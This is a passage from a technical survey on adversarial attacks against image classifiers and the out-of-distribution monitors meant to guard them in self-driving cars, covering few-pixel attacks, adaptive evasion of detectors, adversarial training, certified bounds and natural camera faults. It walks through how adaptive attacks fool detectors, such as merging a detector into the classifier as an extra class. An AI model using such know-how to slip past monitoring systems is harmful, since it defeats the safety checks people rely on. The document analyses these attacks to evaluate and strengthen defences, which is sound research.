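Changing a few pixels can change an attribution map. In the two-pixel example, darkening the first pixel from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the output by only 0.01 but moves all the credit to the second pixel, which the attacker did not change. In deep networks, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* found that the effect of one altered pixel spreads from layer to layer until it covers the whole feature map. CAM and Grad-CAM build their maps from the last of these layers, so a pixel in one corner of the image can affect the attribution in another corner.

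Controlling an attribution map is harder than disturbing it. Kotyan and Vargas examined few-pixel attacks meant only to change the label and found that the attribution often moved towards the altered pixels, which an attacker would want to avoid.

Shamir and colleagues' equation-counting argument gives a very rough idea of how many pixels a forgery might take. In a ReLU network, the same reasoning applies to the cells of a CAM map as to class scores. Setting all 49 cells and the score of the original class means solving 50 equations, which takes about 50 adjustable values, or 17 colour pixels. Fewer might be enough, because a check would not require an exact match. But an attack on real photographs could need many more, because the argument puts no limits on pixel values and leaves out the other 998 ImageNet classes, whose scores must stay below that of the chosen label.

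## Detectors trained or proved to resist small changes

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows what kind of detector it is but not its weights, and one who knows it completely. Some of the detectors failed even against the unaware attacker, and the others failed once the attack took them into account.

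Some of the ten detectors were second neural networks, trained to give a positive score to manipulated images. Carlini and Wagner merged such a detector with the classifier by inventing an extra class, "manipulated", whose score is

(1 + D) × the highest ordinary class score

where D is the detector's score. Suppose the classifier gives 6 to cat and 4 to dog, and D is 0.2. The extra class scores 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If an attacker raises dog to 7 and lowers D to −0.3, the extra class scores only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Dog wins, which means that the label is wrong and the detector has accepted it. Any standard attack on a classifier can search for such an image, because the merged system is just a classifier with one more class.

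This is an adaptive attack, and a detection rate measured without one is weak evidence of security. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* tests OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the network's features. When the attack on CIFAR-10 images targeted the label, the detector's AUROC was 0.81. When it targeted the OOD score, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The classifier's accuracy rose from 42% under the first attack to 78% under the second.

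Neither attack was designed to give the same image both a wrong label and a passing score, which an attacker needs when the object is familiar.

### Training on altered outliers

Adversarial training can make a classifier more resistant, and Chen and colleagues extended it to OOD detection with a method called ALOE. Like outlier exposure, it trains the network on familiar images and on miscellaneous pictures, or outliers, but it alters both during training. The training minimizes

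L(x + δ) + 0.5 × U(u + δ′)

where x is a familiar image and u an outlier. L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and U is a penalty for favouring some classes over others. The attacker chooses the changes δ and δ′ to make each penalty as large as possible within the permitted limit.

With ten classes, U is ln 10, or 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 10%, and 4.15 when it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The network therefore learns to keep the class probabilities for an outlier close to equal, even when someone has altered the outlier to look like a particular class.

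Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with less complete versions of the same training. The table gives the AUROC under an attack that altered both familiar and OOD images by up to 1/255, the same attack they used to test ordinary detectors.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | Traffic signs, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers, none altered | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
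| Altered familiar images, no outliers | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Altered familiar images, unaltered outliers | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| ALOE | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, ALOE recovers most of the detection performance lost to the attack, but with an AUROC of 0.91 it is still a poor monitor. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images under attack, ALOE also accepted 54% of the altered OOD images. On traffic signs, it accepted less than 1%.

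The limit of 1/255 is also very small. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* repeats the test at 8/255, using different OOD images and a version of ALOE retrained for that limit. It also introduces its own defence, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD).

ATD works on features from an adversarially trained classifier instead of on the image itself. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the features of familiar images from those of outliers. Real outliers never cover everything a camera might see, so a third network, the generator, learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as familiar. During training, the attack alters the familiar images and the real outliers. Attacking the generated examples too made the results worse, perhaps because they keep changing as the generator learns.

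The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, always aimed at the detector.

| Detector | Unaltered | Familiar altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, largest softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

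The third column of figures matters most for a safety monitor, because it covers attacks that try to get an unfamiliar image accepted. ALOE is close to guessing there, while ATD keeps most of its performance against an attack with ten times as many steps. Much of ATD's resistance comes from its robust features. Replacing them with those of an ordinary feature extractor reduced its AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both sets were altered.

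These results come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them. The attacks also make small changes across the whole image. Classifiers trained against such changes gain some resistance to few-pixel attacks, so hardened detectors may too, but the ALOE and ATD experiments didn't test this.

### Bounding the output instead of searching for an attack

A certificate is a proof that no harmful change exists within a stated limit, which removes the need to search for one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that a network's confidence on an OOD image stays low under any change within that limit. They use interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

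One neuron is enough to see how it works. Suppose it receives two pixels and computes

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the output is 0.4. Now let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The output is largest when the pixel with the positive weight is at its maximum and the one with the negative weight at its minimum:

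2 × 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7

The opposite choice gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. Whatever the attacker does, the output stays between 0.1 and 0.7. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the calculation repeats layer by layer up to the class scores.

The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method treats a layer's inputs as independent. If two neurons both copy x₁, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the bound for an ordinary network is useless, and developers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

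The last step turns ranges into a limit on confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues bound how far each class score can lead every other. If no class in a ten-class network can lead another by more than 0.5, the confidence cannot exceed

1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−0.5)) = 0.155

The GOOD training method adds this kind of bound to the training objective for outliers. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. The network's confidence in any class provably stays at or below 22.7% if each colour value changes by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

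Some of the training outliers showed the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. Forcing low confidence on those outliers also lowered the network's confidence on familiar images, and the AUROC against unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.70. The CIFAR-10 version in the table avoids most of this problem by applying the bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each training batch.

The guaranteed AUROC uses the highest confidence the bound allows for each OOD image, while the attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence the researchers' attacks found. Only the OOD images change in either case.

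| Familiar images | OOD images | Limit | Label accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST digits | Letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

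For house numbers, the guaranteed score is close to the measured one. For letters, the two are far apart, and the true worst-case score could lie anywhere between them. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed score is worse than guessing, but outlier exposure, which works well on unaltered images, scored only 0.11 when attacked under the same limit on pixel changes.

The certificates reduce accuracy only slightly. Ordinary networks of the same design label 95.5% of house numbers, 99.4% of digits and 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with interval bounds to keep its labels the same under pixel changes of up to 2/255 reached only 71.2%. GOOD has an easier task because its certificates don't cover familiar images, so an attacker can still change the label the network gives a familiar image or make the detector reject it.

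Testing GOOD also showed that proofs are useful because attacks can miss a detector's weaknesses. Around an outlier, every unit in some layer may output zero, so the gradient vanishes and a gradient-based attack can't tell how to change the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to restart their attacks from several points and reuse altered images from other networks to avoid overestimating the resistance of some detectors.

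The proof covers small changes to OOD images that the developers tested. A monitor on the road receives the altered image without the original, so the guaranteed AUROC is evidence about new images only if they resemble the test set. The proof also doesn't cover turning one pixel from black to white, which changes its values by 1, a hundred times the limit on CIFAR-10.

### Rotations, colours and invented images

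Resistance to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, let an attacker vary OOD images in ways a camera might plausibly record. In one set of variations, the attacker could rotate, shift, stretch and skew the picture. In another, it could adjust brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For a third, they trained an image generator on the OOD pictures and let the attacker choose from the new pictures it could produce.

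The first two give the attacker only five and four numbers to adjust, respectively, whereas changing every colour value would mean adjusting 3,072. The search needs only the detector's score. It makes random moves and usually keeps those that make the image look more familiar to the detector, but it sometimes accepts worse ones to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it returns the most familiar-looking image it has found. Because the search is guided by the detector's score, it counts as an adaptive attack.

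The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers. GOOD, ATOM and ACET (adversarial training on outliers) were trained to resist small changes across the whole image. CSI was not, but its training included transformations similar to the first two sets.

| Detector | Unaltered | Small whole-image change | Geometry | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
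| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

GOOD, the only detector with a proof of robustness, did worst under geometric and colour changes. CSI showed the reverse pattern, resisting the transformations used in its training but not the faint change. ATOM was a partial exception, performing well until the attacker could choose a generated image. With faces instead of house numbers, its AUROC for generated images was 0.771.

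ATOM's 0.992 under small whole-image changes, however, came from Yoon and colleagues' attack, which used no gradients and a limit of 0.01. With gradients and a limit three times as large, its AUROC in the ATD comparison was 0.447, so the 0.992 does not show that ATOM resists stronger attacks. A detector's resistance depends on the kind of change, its size and how well the attack searches for it, and no single figure covers all three. The variations did not include few-pixel changes, so these detectors' resistance to them is unknown.

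### Three defences from 2025 and 2026

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) addresses a problem with adversarial training, which tends to find weights whose error rises sharply when they shift slightly. For example, one set of weights might have an error of 0.10 that rises to 1.10 after a small shift, while another has an error of 0.15 that rises to 0.16. Ordinary training would select the first set because its initial error is lower, but sharpness-aware training minimizes the worst error among nearby weights, so it would select the second.

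Their defence combines this with features arranged in two curved spaces. On a sphere, images of the same class cluster around a common centre, and the centres of different classes are spaced apart. A hyperbolic space suits classes with subdivisions because it has room for ever finer branches. The detector scores an image by its position among these features and needs no outliers for training.

Li and colleagues report an AUROC 7.5 percentage points above the best earlier defence on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points above it on CIFAR-100. The share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold fell by 15 and 18 points. These are averages over six conditions, one of which has no attack, so they aren't comparable with ATD's figures for a single attack. Under the threat model, the attacker has full access to the network, but Jitter, the attack used in training, pushes the class probabilities away from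 the correct label, whereas the detector scores the features. The gains therefore don't show that the detector resists an adaptive attack, one that optimizes the OOD score.

A cheaper approach leaves the network as it is. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present ROSS, which makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and computes an existing OOD score for every copy. It takes the median, m, and measures how much the scores vary around it, v. (Here v is the median distance from the median, and high scores mean familiar.) The final score is

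min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + 0.05/v)

where t is a value that 95% of familiar images exceed. Take t = 2. An image with a median of 2.4 and a variation of 0.1 scores 2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.6. If the variation is only 0.02, it scores 2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 3.4. An image with a median of 1.5 scores 1.5 however stable it is.

The stability bonus spreads out the scores of images above t but never moves a score across t. A monitor with its threshold at t would accept the same images using the median alone, so in that case the smoothing provides all the protection.

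The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 when the attacker altered only the OOD images. The boundary distance estimates how far an image's features lie from the nearest decision boundary.

| Underlying score | 4/255, alone | 4/255, with ROSS | 8/255, alone | 8/255, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Boundary distance | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

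ROSS raises every figure, but at 8/255 the best version still accepts 82% of the altered OOD images at the usual threshold. Noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, the AUROC of one version was 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 under the strongest attack. At 0.1, the chosen setting, the figures were 0.85 and 0.54.

These attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score and ignored the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues argue that this makes a stronger attack when the noise is mild, because the underlying score gives a cleaner direction. They checked this with an adaptive attack that targeted ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise. It lowered AUROC by about three points less. The check makes the results more credible but not conclusive, because it used only five noisy copies, one dataset and a limit of 4/255.

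ROSS has a more basic weakness against few-pixel changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can mask a change of 0.03, but not a pixel that has gone from black to white. That pixel stays bright in all 25 copies, so taking the median doesn't remove its effect.

The third defence, *USAD*, checks a batch of images instead of a single one. It tests whether the batch could come from the same source as a reference set of clean images. One of its two statistics measures how widely the classifier's features spread across the batch. The other measures how each image's features respond to random noise. Noise tends to affect manipulated images differently because many of them lie near a decision boundary.

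USAD sets the threshold by mixing the batch with the reference images, splitting the mixture at random many times and computing the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones. The false-alarm rate on clean batches is at most 5%, as long as the reference set represents the images seen in operation.

USAD's near-perfect detection of images with 10 to 100 altered pixels was measured on batches, so it doesn't show that the method could pick out one such image. The sparse images came from Sparse-PGD, which in its standard form targets only the label. The published adaptive attack instead changed whole CIFAR-10 images by up to 4/255 and was designed to produce wrong labels while keeping USAD's own statistic low. USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten images and 99.8% of batches of twenty. On batches of ten, detection with the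 feature-spread statistic alone fell from 100% to 19%, so combining it with the noise response made a large difference.

Every image in those batches was manipulated. In batches of 50 images, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 were manipulated with ordinary PGD and 35% of the time when ten were. An attacker who needs to fool a car for only a few frames could manipulate far fewer images than that. A car that tested three batches a second at a 5% false-alarm rate would also get a false alarm about every seven seconds. The test also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive frames of the same street are not. USAD's developers intend it for a company monitoring queries to its model, which is a better fit.

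### Hiding most of the picture

Certificates for few-pixel changes need a different kind of randomness from added noise. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the pixels instead. The classifier labels the image from a small random selection of pixels, repeats this with many other selections, and returns the most common label.

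An altered pixel can affect a vote only if the selection includes it. Suppose the classifier sees 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and an attacker changes eight. The chance that a selection misses all eight is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) = 0.62

The attacker can therefore influence at most 38% of the votes, whatever values the altered pixels take. If 90% of selections originally gave the label "7", at least 52% still do, and the answer stays the same. With 12 altered pixels, the attacker could influence 51% of the votes, and this argument could not certify even a unanimous result. Showing the classifier fewer pixels extends the guarantee to more altered pixels but makes the digits harder to recognize.

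Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST images against any change to eight pixels. This compares well with Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack, which needed a median of seven pixels to fool ordinary networks. On ImageNet the median certificate was 16 pixels out of 50,176, while the best attacks on ordinary networks need about 50 to fool nearly all of them. The share of votes is estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated high probability. Certification also takes thousands of runs of the network for each image, which is a serious burden when a camera delivers many frames a second.

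If each selection voted to accept or reject the image instead of voting for a class label, the same arithmetic would certify an OOD detector against few-pixel changes. It would take an experiment to find out whether a detector that sees 6% of the pixels could still recognize unfamiliar objects.

### Checking every set of pixels

An exact verifier either proves that no change to a given number of pixels alters an existing network's label or finds a change that does. It doesn't need random votes or special training. Verification is difficult because an attacker could choose from so many sets of pixels.

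| Pixels changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 523,776 | 1.3 billion |
| 3 | 80 million | 178 million | 21 trillion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

Even if each test took a thousandth of a second, testing every set of five pixels would take 77 years for a single MNIST digit and about 84 billion years for an ImageNet photograph.

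Each check covers every possible value of the chosen pixels at once. In the one-neuron example, the output stays between 0 and 1.2 when x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ is fixed at 0.3. A verifier bounds the output of the whole network in the same way, usually with tighter methods than interval bounds.

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduces Calzone, a verifier that avoids most of the checks. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any five of them can, so one proof covers 2,118,760 five-pixel sets. In principle, about 1.2 million sets of 50 could cover all 2.4 trillion five-pixel sets, but in practice the sets of 50 overlap and more are needed. Larger sets are also harder to prove safe because more pixels vary at once. When a proof fails, Calzone divides the set into smaller ones and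 tries again. It handled changes of up to five pixels, typically within minutes, though the hardest cases took hours.

CoVerD, its successor, uses coverings with sets of different sizes and predicts which covering will be quickest before building it. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports that CoVerD cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1 and reached somewhat larger numbers of pixels. The proofs cover one image at a time, at MNIST and CIFAR-10 size. They can support an analysis before a system goes into service but are far too slow to run in a moving car.

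The proofs also cover only the classifier, without its monitor. If the monitor is itself a network of similar units, a verifier could in principle check both together for any five-pixel change to a given image that produces a wrong label the monitor accepts. The result would directly settle the 2020 claim about few-pixel changes for that image, but not for others.

### Certified attribution maps

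Attribution maps can also be certified. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) compute maps for many noisy copies of an image and mark the highest-ranked pixels in each. If a large enough majority of the copies agree about a pixel, the method can prove that no small change to the image would change whether that pixel is marked. It works with any attribution method, and they applied it to 12 of them on five ImageNet networks.

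The guarantee covers changes that are small in L2 distance. The certified distance is the standard deviation of the noise times a factor that grows with the share of noisy copies that agree. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and 90% agreement, it is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73. To cover that at the same noise level, all but about two copies in a trillion would have to agree. Nobody can run enough copies to establish such a majority, so in practice the guarantee does not cover even one fully altered pixel.

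A stable attribution map can also help an attacker. The forgeries by Zhang and colleagues changed the label but kept the original map, so a proof that the map can't change would not have stopped them. Such a proof protects only against false alarms. To avoid accepting a wrong label, an attribution check would need a certificate for the label too, or a guarantee like *EnsembleSHAP*'s that the map will reveal some of the altered features.

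## Pixel faults that arise without an attacker

Adaptive attacks and certificates both concern the worst change that someone could make within a limit. A car's camera seldom meets an optimized image, so a monitor that fails in the worst case might still work well on the road. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, provide a formula that makes this objection precise. They define a monitor's safety gain as

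∫ p(x) [R₁(x) − R₀(x)] dx

where p(x) is the likelihood of meeting input x in operation, and R₁ and R₀ measure how safe the system is after that input with and without the monitor. For a classifier, R can simply be 0 if the system accepts a wrong label and 1 otherwise. Suppose the network mislabels one frame in 1,000 for natural reasons and the monitor catches 80% of these errors. The gain is 0.0008. If one frame in a billion is a manipulated image, catching every one of them would add only 0.000000001.

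The weak point is p(x), the probability of an input x. Because an attacker chooses the input, engineers can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from any collection of road images. They also usually don't know how often a rare natural fault will occur, or whether it will do the same damage as a change chosen by an attacker.

### Moving the same change to another pixel

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* compares changing a well-chosen pixel with changing an arbitrary one. The experiment used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the small, early convolutional network LeNet and the much deeper ResNet. For every image on which the one-pixel attack had succeeded, the researchers applied the same colour change to the original image at a random pixel and, separately, at one of the eight pixels adjacent to the attacked pixel.

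| Position of the altered pixel | LeNet | ResNet | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the attack | 59% | 33% | 5,000 images |
| Adjacent | 33.1% | 31.3% | successful attacks |
| Random | 4.9% | 3.1% | successful attacks |

The last two rows cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, 2,934 with LeNet and 1,638 with ResNet. If a random pixel never works on the images where the attack failed, its success rate over all 5,000 images is about 2.9% for LeNet and 1.0% for ResNet. These rates still slightly overstate how often a fully random change would succeed, because the attacker chose the colour.

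Adjacent pixels work so much better because each convolutional filter covers a small block of pixels, so a change one pixel away affects many of the same units. The weak spots are therefore small regions rather than single pixels, which helps an attacker who narrowly misses the intended pixel. It may also make a speck of dirt more dangerous than a dead pixel, because the speck covers more of the image and is more likely to touch a weak region.

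### Dead pixels, dirt and rain

Camera sensors develop bad pixels. According to *FixPix* (2023), which presents a method for finding and repairing them, the defects are permanent and accumulate over the sensor's life. A fixed map of defective pixels misses those that appear later, and repairs that rely on neighbouring pixels fail when the neighbours are defective too.

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, simulated three kinds of defect at random positions: dead pixels (black), hot pixels (white) and stuck pixels (a random colour). With up to five per image, hot pixels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 6%. On MNIST, hot pixels cut accuracy by roughly 45% and stuck pixels by 30%, while dead pixels had almost no effect because the background of a digit is already black.

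Two random defects reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by at most 2%. By contrast, Croce and Hein's CornerSearch, which selects the pixels to change, fooled a CIFAR-10 network by changing a median of two pixels. It is also easier to train a network to tolerate random defects than selected changes. After training on digits with seven hot pixels, the MNIST network correctly labelled more than 97% of images containing two defects of any of the three kinds.

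Results on thumbnail images don't reliably predict how faults in a car's camera affect object detection. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) tested six object detectors on KITTI street scenes with 130 versions of simulated camera faults. It measured average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The table gives results for two detectors. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the average over all versions of the fault and the second is the worst result.

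| Fault | FastBox | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 88% |
| Dirt on the lens, 36 versions | 86%, 78% | 86%, 78% |
| Broken or scratched lens, 16 versions | 83%, 68% | 82%, 60% |
| Raindrops, 5 versions | 71%, 38% | 67%, 21% |

Dead pixels did much less harm than rain. Ceccarelli and Secci scattered 1, 50, 200 or 500 black pixels over the image, and also tried solid black lines. The largest loss on any detector was from 88% to 84%, with 500 dead pixels on ResNet50. Faults that altered the whole picture were far worse. Removing the colour left all four single-camera detectors below 10%. With a fairly strong blur, no detector exceeded 60%, although a person could still make out the vehicles.

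The same study put faults into the camera of a simulated car that steered by images of 384 by 160 pixels. The car had four collisions in 150 runs with a clean camera and five with one dead pixel in the bottom right corner, which is no real difference. The results for 200 dead pixels are less clear, because Ceccarelli and Secci describe the driving network as robust to them but later cite the collisions under this fault as evidence that visually small faults matter. The network's training had also included images with missing pixels, which prepared it for such faults better than most networks.

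These tests are too short to reveal rare failures. The whole campaign simulated about 80 hours of driving over 18 conditions, less than four and a half hours each. A dead pixel stays in place for the life of the sensor while the scene moves behind it, so it could coincide with a weak region in any frame. One wrong frame may do no harm, but repeated label changes can stop a tracker from following an object, as they did before the Uber crash in Arizona.

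Engineers can look for the dangerous cases instead of waiting for them. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system that combines cameras with lidar. They wrote models of realistic faults, 16 of them for the camera. In the raindrop model, a pixel under a streak of rain becomes

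t × original + (1 − t) × noise

where t is the transparency of the streak. With t = 0.6, an original brightness of 0.8 and noise of 0.1, the new value is 0.52. An evolutionary search varied such settings to find faults that made the car unsafe, and ran each scenario with and without the fault to confirm that the fault was responsible. More than 60% of the violations also occurred in physical tests with a real Apollo vehicle.

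Like an adaptive attack, this search looks for the worst case, but it covers only faults that could happen by accident. The physical tests make its findings much more relevant to ordinary driving than results from an optimized set of coloured dots. The findings don't measure how likely such a fault is, though, because the search is designed to favour harmful settings.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and underrepresent hardware, calibration and software faults. They released software that simulates 94 kinds of fault in cameras, lidar and radar. They also point out that sensor problems are split between two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a dead pixel, and ISO 21448 covers the limits of equipment that works as designed, such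 as a camera's poor view in rain.

### How monitors respond to faulty images

Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, tested a monitor on simulated pixel defects. The monitor compares the distribution of confidence scores in a batch of images with the distribution recorded when the camera was known to work, and finds the confidence level at which the shares of images scoring below it differ most. Suppose that level is 0.9, with half the reference images scoring below it and 70% of a new batch of 100. The gap of 0.20 exceeds 0.134, the threshold for this batch size at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the monitor raises an alarm.

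When Sun and Lampert turned 1% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs black or white (about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph), confidence shifted noticeably on most of the five networks they tested. The exception was NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five, whose scores barely changed. When every pixel was randomly black or white, NASNetAlarge was more confident than on real photographs and always classified the image as "window screen". A confidence threshold would have accepted these images, even though no attacker had optimized them.

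A batch test suits a permanent defect, which affects every image the camera takes, but not a single manipulated frame, which shifts the distribution of a 100-image batch by at most 0.01. The activation monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, which checks images one at a time, rejected every street scene with scattered black and white pixels. So there is some evidence that monitors detect heavy pixel damage, but little evidence on whether they detect the few defects a working camera is likely to have.

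Results for other natural disturbances are discouraging. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets that included noise, weather, new classes and a simple attack. The monitors were one that reconstructs the image, the activation monitor from *Outside the Box*, and ODIN. A monitor scored 1 if it was always right, 0 if it did no better than guessing and −1 if it was always wrong. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow but −0.28 in heavy fog. In snow and fog on CIFAR-10, the activation monitor rejected every image, including the unaltered ones.

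Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the three monitors are no more accurate than a random one. The thresholds may be partly responsible, since this score, unlike the AUROC, depends on where the developers set them. The classifier was also a small LeNet. Still, the monitors failed in fog without an attacker, so dismissing adversarial tests as unrealistic would not explain these results.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

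*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that random and adversarial errors have the same source. If a network sometimes misclassifies an image after random noise is added, then for geometric reasons a much smaller, well-chosen change will probably also cause an error.

The simplest case is a flat decision boundary. Add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every colour value, and suppose that 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label. The noise moves the image in a random direction, but only movement straight towards the boundary affects the label. That part of the movement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels there are. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be

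2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233

away in L2 distance. In general, the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

A noisy copy typically lies about 167 times farther from the original image than the nearest error does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Almost all of this random change runs parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can direct the whole change towards it.

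Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted relationship. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it had become more resistant to small changes but not to noise.

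The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related guarantee for boundaries of any shape. With the same noise and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.233 of an error. This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not the clean photograph, and it allows pixel values outside the range a camera can record.

### What the argument implies for a few pixels

This argument uses L2 distances, so it doesn't show that changing five pixels will work. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.73, more than seven times the distance to the boundary, but most of that movement may be parallel to the boundary.

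The flat case, in which all 150,528 values have equal influence, permits a rough estimate. Changing one value by its full range moves the image a distance of 1/388 towards the boundary, since 388 is the square root of 150,528. Covering a distance of 0.233 therefore takes 91 changes, which fit in 31 colour pixels. If each value can move by only half its range in the useful direction, it takes 61 pixels. Equal influence is the hardest case for the attacker, and a few very influential values would reduce the number of pixels needed.

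This is close to the 50 to 100 pixels that the best attacks need on ordinary ImageNet networks, but the agreement could be a coincidence. Changing 91 values by their full range moves the image a distance of 9.5. Ford and colleagues searched for errors only up to a distance of 1, and the boundary may curve well before 9.5.

A simpler argument, which needs no geometry, links random pixel defects to attacks. If five defects in random places sometimes change an image's label, then some set of five pixel changes does so, and an attacker who tries enough sets will find one. The existence of such a set is much weaker evidence that random defects will cause errors, because harmful sets may be so rare that no camera ever develops one.

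### A warning about testing or a security problem

Jha, Rushby and Shankar see nearby misclassified images as a sign of failures that testing will miss, because road tests sample only a tiny part of what a camera could record. Ford and colleagues give this view its best support. They found that errors in noise and errors under attack belong to the same region of misclassified images, at least in the examples they plotted. They also found a failure that no one had designed, in which an ImageNet network correctly labelled 57% of very noisy images but only 10% of the publicly released copies, which differed by subtle traces of file compression.

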